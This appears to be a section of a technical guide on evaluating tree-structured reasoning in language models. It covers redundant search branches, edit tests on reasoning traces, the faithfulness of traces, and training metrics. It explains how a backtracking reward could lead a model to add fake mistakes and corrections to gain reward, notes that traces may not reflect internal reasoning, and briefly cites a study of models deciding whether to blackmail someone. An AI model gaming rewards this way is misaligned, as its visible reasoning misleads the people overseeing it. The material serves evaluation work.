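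*Chopping Trees* (2025) tested how much of a search is redundant. Its method converts each candidate step into a vector that represents its meaning, groups steps that branch from the same point and have similar vectors, and keeps only the step in each group that a reward model scores highest. The paper reports that the search explored 85% to 90% fewer nodes, with accuracy typically within 5% of the strongest baseline. The search also ran about 2.3 times as fast as the same search without grouping.

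The detailed results are somewhat weaker. The node counts come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the 85% to 90% reduction matches the drop in nodes generated, which fell from 214 to 31 per problem on MATH-500. The number of nodes explored fell by 75% to 78%. Accuracy was more than 5 points below the best baseline in three of the eight combinations of model and test, all on GSM8K, so some of the discarded steps may have been useful. The paper acknowledges that steps with similar wording can differ in logic. In the Game of 24, "4 + 4 = 8" and "10 − 4 = 6" look much alike, but only one leads to a solution.

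Bamberger and colleagues measured redundancy in creative writing. Eight branches from an ordinary Tree of Thoughts produced an average of 2.0 distinct answers at a low temperature and 2.8 at a high one. Choosing each branch from a list of named options raised the averages to 4.2 and 4.9. Redundancy may differ in mathematics, although the tests on Parallel-R1 described earlier also found many near-identical paths.

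To check a trained model, an evaluator can sample about 100 forks and count the truly different continuations at each one. In a number puzzle, a program can compare the remaining numbers exactly. In mathematics, a person or a second model has to judge whether two branches use different ideas, and a person should check some of the second model's judgements.

### Edit the tree and see whether the answer follows

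An answer depends on a tree if changing the tree changes the answer. To test this, an evaluator stops the trace partway, edits a branch and lets the model continue. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* did this in its answer-graph tests by replacing an operation. The evaluator should run several continuations from both the edited and unedited traces, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
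|---|---|---|
| Delete a failed branch | The branch had little influence, or the model tried it again | The failure influenced later steps |
| Delete the successful branch | The model found the solution again or didn't need the branch | The answer probably depended on it |
| Put a wrong result in the successful branch | The model corrected or ignored it | The model used the result |
| Reword a branch without changing its meaning | The expected result | The wording matters as well as the content |

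An unchanged answer after an edit to the trace is hard to interpret, because the model may have read the edit and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open models, including false facts, wrong steps and unrelated Wikipedia text. The models usually still reached the right answer. In many cases they wrote something like "Wait" and corrected the problem, so they had read the edited text. Wikipedia text made traces 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. The evaluator should therefore record what the model writes after an edit and how long it takes to recover. Every tested model could already solve all the problems, which made recovery easier.

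Rewording a trace lowered accuracy more consistently than the other edits, although the rewording was meant to preserve the content. It removed many expressions of doubt, and most models then stopped much sooner. Using another model to polish training traces could cause similar harm.

Editing steps one at a time can also miss their influence on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that editing a single step rarely changed the answer, because the model could recover it from the other steps. Editing a whole branch, along with any later text that repeats its result, is a better test.

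In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) account for such repetition by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average of the two changes in the model's confidence in its original answer. For example, if changing a step lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.40 to 0.10 with them changed, the score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The first test alone would give 0.02, which would make the step look almost irrelevant.

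On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for a smaller Qwen3.6 model. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work, so a visible check doesn't prove that the model used it. In another model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. Changing numbers tests calculations better than it tests decisions to try another approach. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences about plans and uncertainty affected the answer more than calculations did, so forks and returns are good places to edit first.

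*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines another weakness of handwritten edits, mainly in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences written by people or taken from other contexts changed the decisions very little, while sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. The models also often restated an idea after it was deleted.

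For a tree, an evaluator could cut the trace just before a branch, sample many continuations, and compare the answers from those that include the branch's idea with the answers from those that never do. This takes more computation than editing the trace by hand, but the text remains typical of what the model writes.

To test the harm done by failed branches, Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace:

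| Model and branch | With the failed branch | Branch deleted | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting failed branches raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Some of this gain may come from using only traces that had ended in wrong answers, since removing any late part of such a trace could give the model a better chance. A stronger test would also delete equally long passages that aren't failed branches and include traces with right answers.

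Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted misleading steps into traces for multiple-choice questions, for example by moving each answer to the next letter. A model passed if it corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA-Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ passed 40% of the time when the shifted letters appeared in an ordinary step and 69% of the time when they appeared in a backtracking step. The other five models showed the same pattern, so backtracking steps had more influence than ordinary ones.

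They also changed the conclusion at the end of the trace. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave the new answer 41% of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 82% on easier factual questions. A version trained further with reinforcement learning did so only 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. Ignoring a false conclusion can improve accuracy, but it makes the trace a less reliable guide to the answer. One pair of models doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

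On GPQA-Diamond, most of the models also changed their answer about 30% of the time when they could write an explanation after the trace instead of answering immediately. An evaluator should test both conditions, because the model may keep reasoning in the explanation.

### Why rewarding visible reasoning can backfire

A correctness reward favours a branch only if the branch tends to occur with right answers, whereas a reward for branches or backtracks also rewards text that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a trace with a backtrack earns another 0.2. On an easy question, a model that already has the answer can earn 1.2 points by adding a mistake and correcting it. Training can then make backtracks more common without making the model reconsider its reasoning more often.

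When training doesn't reward backtracking, a backtrack can be a sign that the model's answer is changing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at about the same pace as its internal activity, though the match was looser for GPT-OSS 120B. Backtracks appeared almost only in traces where the predicted answer shifted substantially, but not reliably at the moment of the shift. Rewarding backtracking could weaken the link between backtracks and these shifts. There is little direct evidence on this, although the branching reward in Parallel-R1 made branches far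 more common without consistently improving accuracy.

The opposite problem is a model that searches without writing the search down. Qin and colleagues' Countdown models improved when trained on traces that omitted intermediate steps. The size of a written tree can therefore be a poor measure of how much a model has searched.

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, measured trees in the traces of four frontier models on 80 competition mathematics problems. Width is the largest number of nodes at any one stage of the solution, and depth is the furthest stage reached. The figures are medians:

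| Model | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

The trees have similar depths, but Sonnet 5's tree has five times as many nodes as Astra's. Astra often doesn't write out routine calculations. It may also choose better steps from the start, or it may reject bad ones without writing them down. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, and Luo and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect the models' internal reasoning. A reward for wide trees would penalize solutions like Astra's even when they are correct.

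### What to log during training

- **Accuracy at a fixed token budget**, on problems not used in training, compared with a run that rewards only correctness. If the tree model has no lead, the extra rewards may not be worth keeping.
- **Each reward component separately.** A rising total with falling accuracy is the clearest warning of a bad trade.
- **Length of right and wrong answers.** A sudden drop can mean guessing, and a sudden rise can mean padding.
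- **Share of answer groups with no correct answer.** Without a gate, only the secondary rewards shape the updates from these groups.
- **Pass@k alongside single-answer accuracy.** If only the second rises, the model may be losing variety.
- **Backtracks per trace, and how many lead to a different step or answer.** More backtracks with fewer real changes suggest imitation.
- **Distinct branches per fork.** A growing number of branches with no more distinct ones means repetition.
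- **Results of the edit tests**, on the same 100 or so traces at each checkpoint. The standard error can be as large as 5 points, so small changes mean little.
- **A few of the highest-reward traces, read by a person.** This can reveal exploits that none of the other measures cover.
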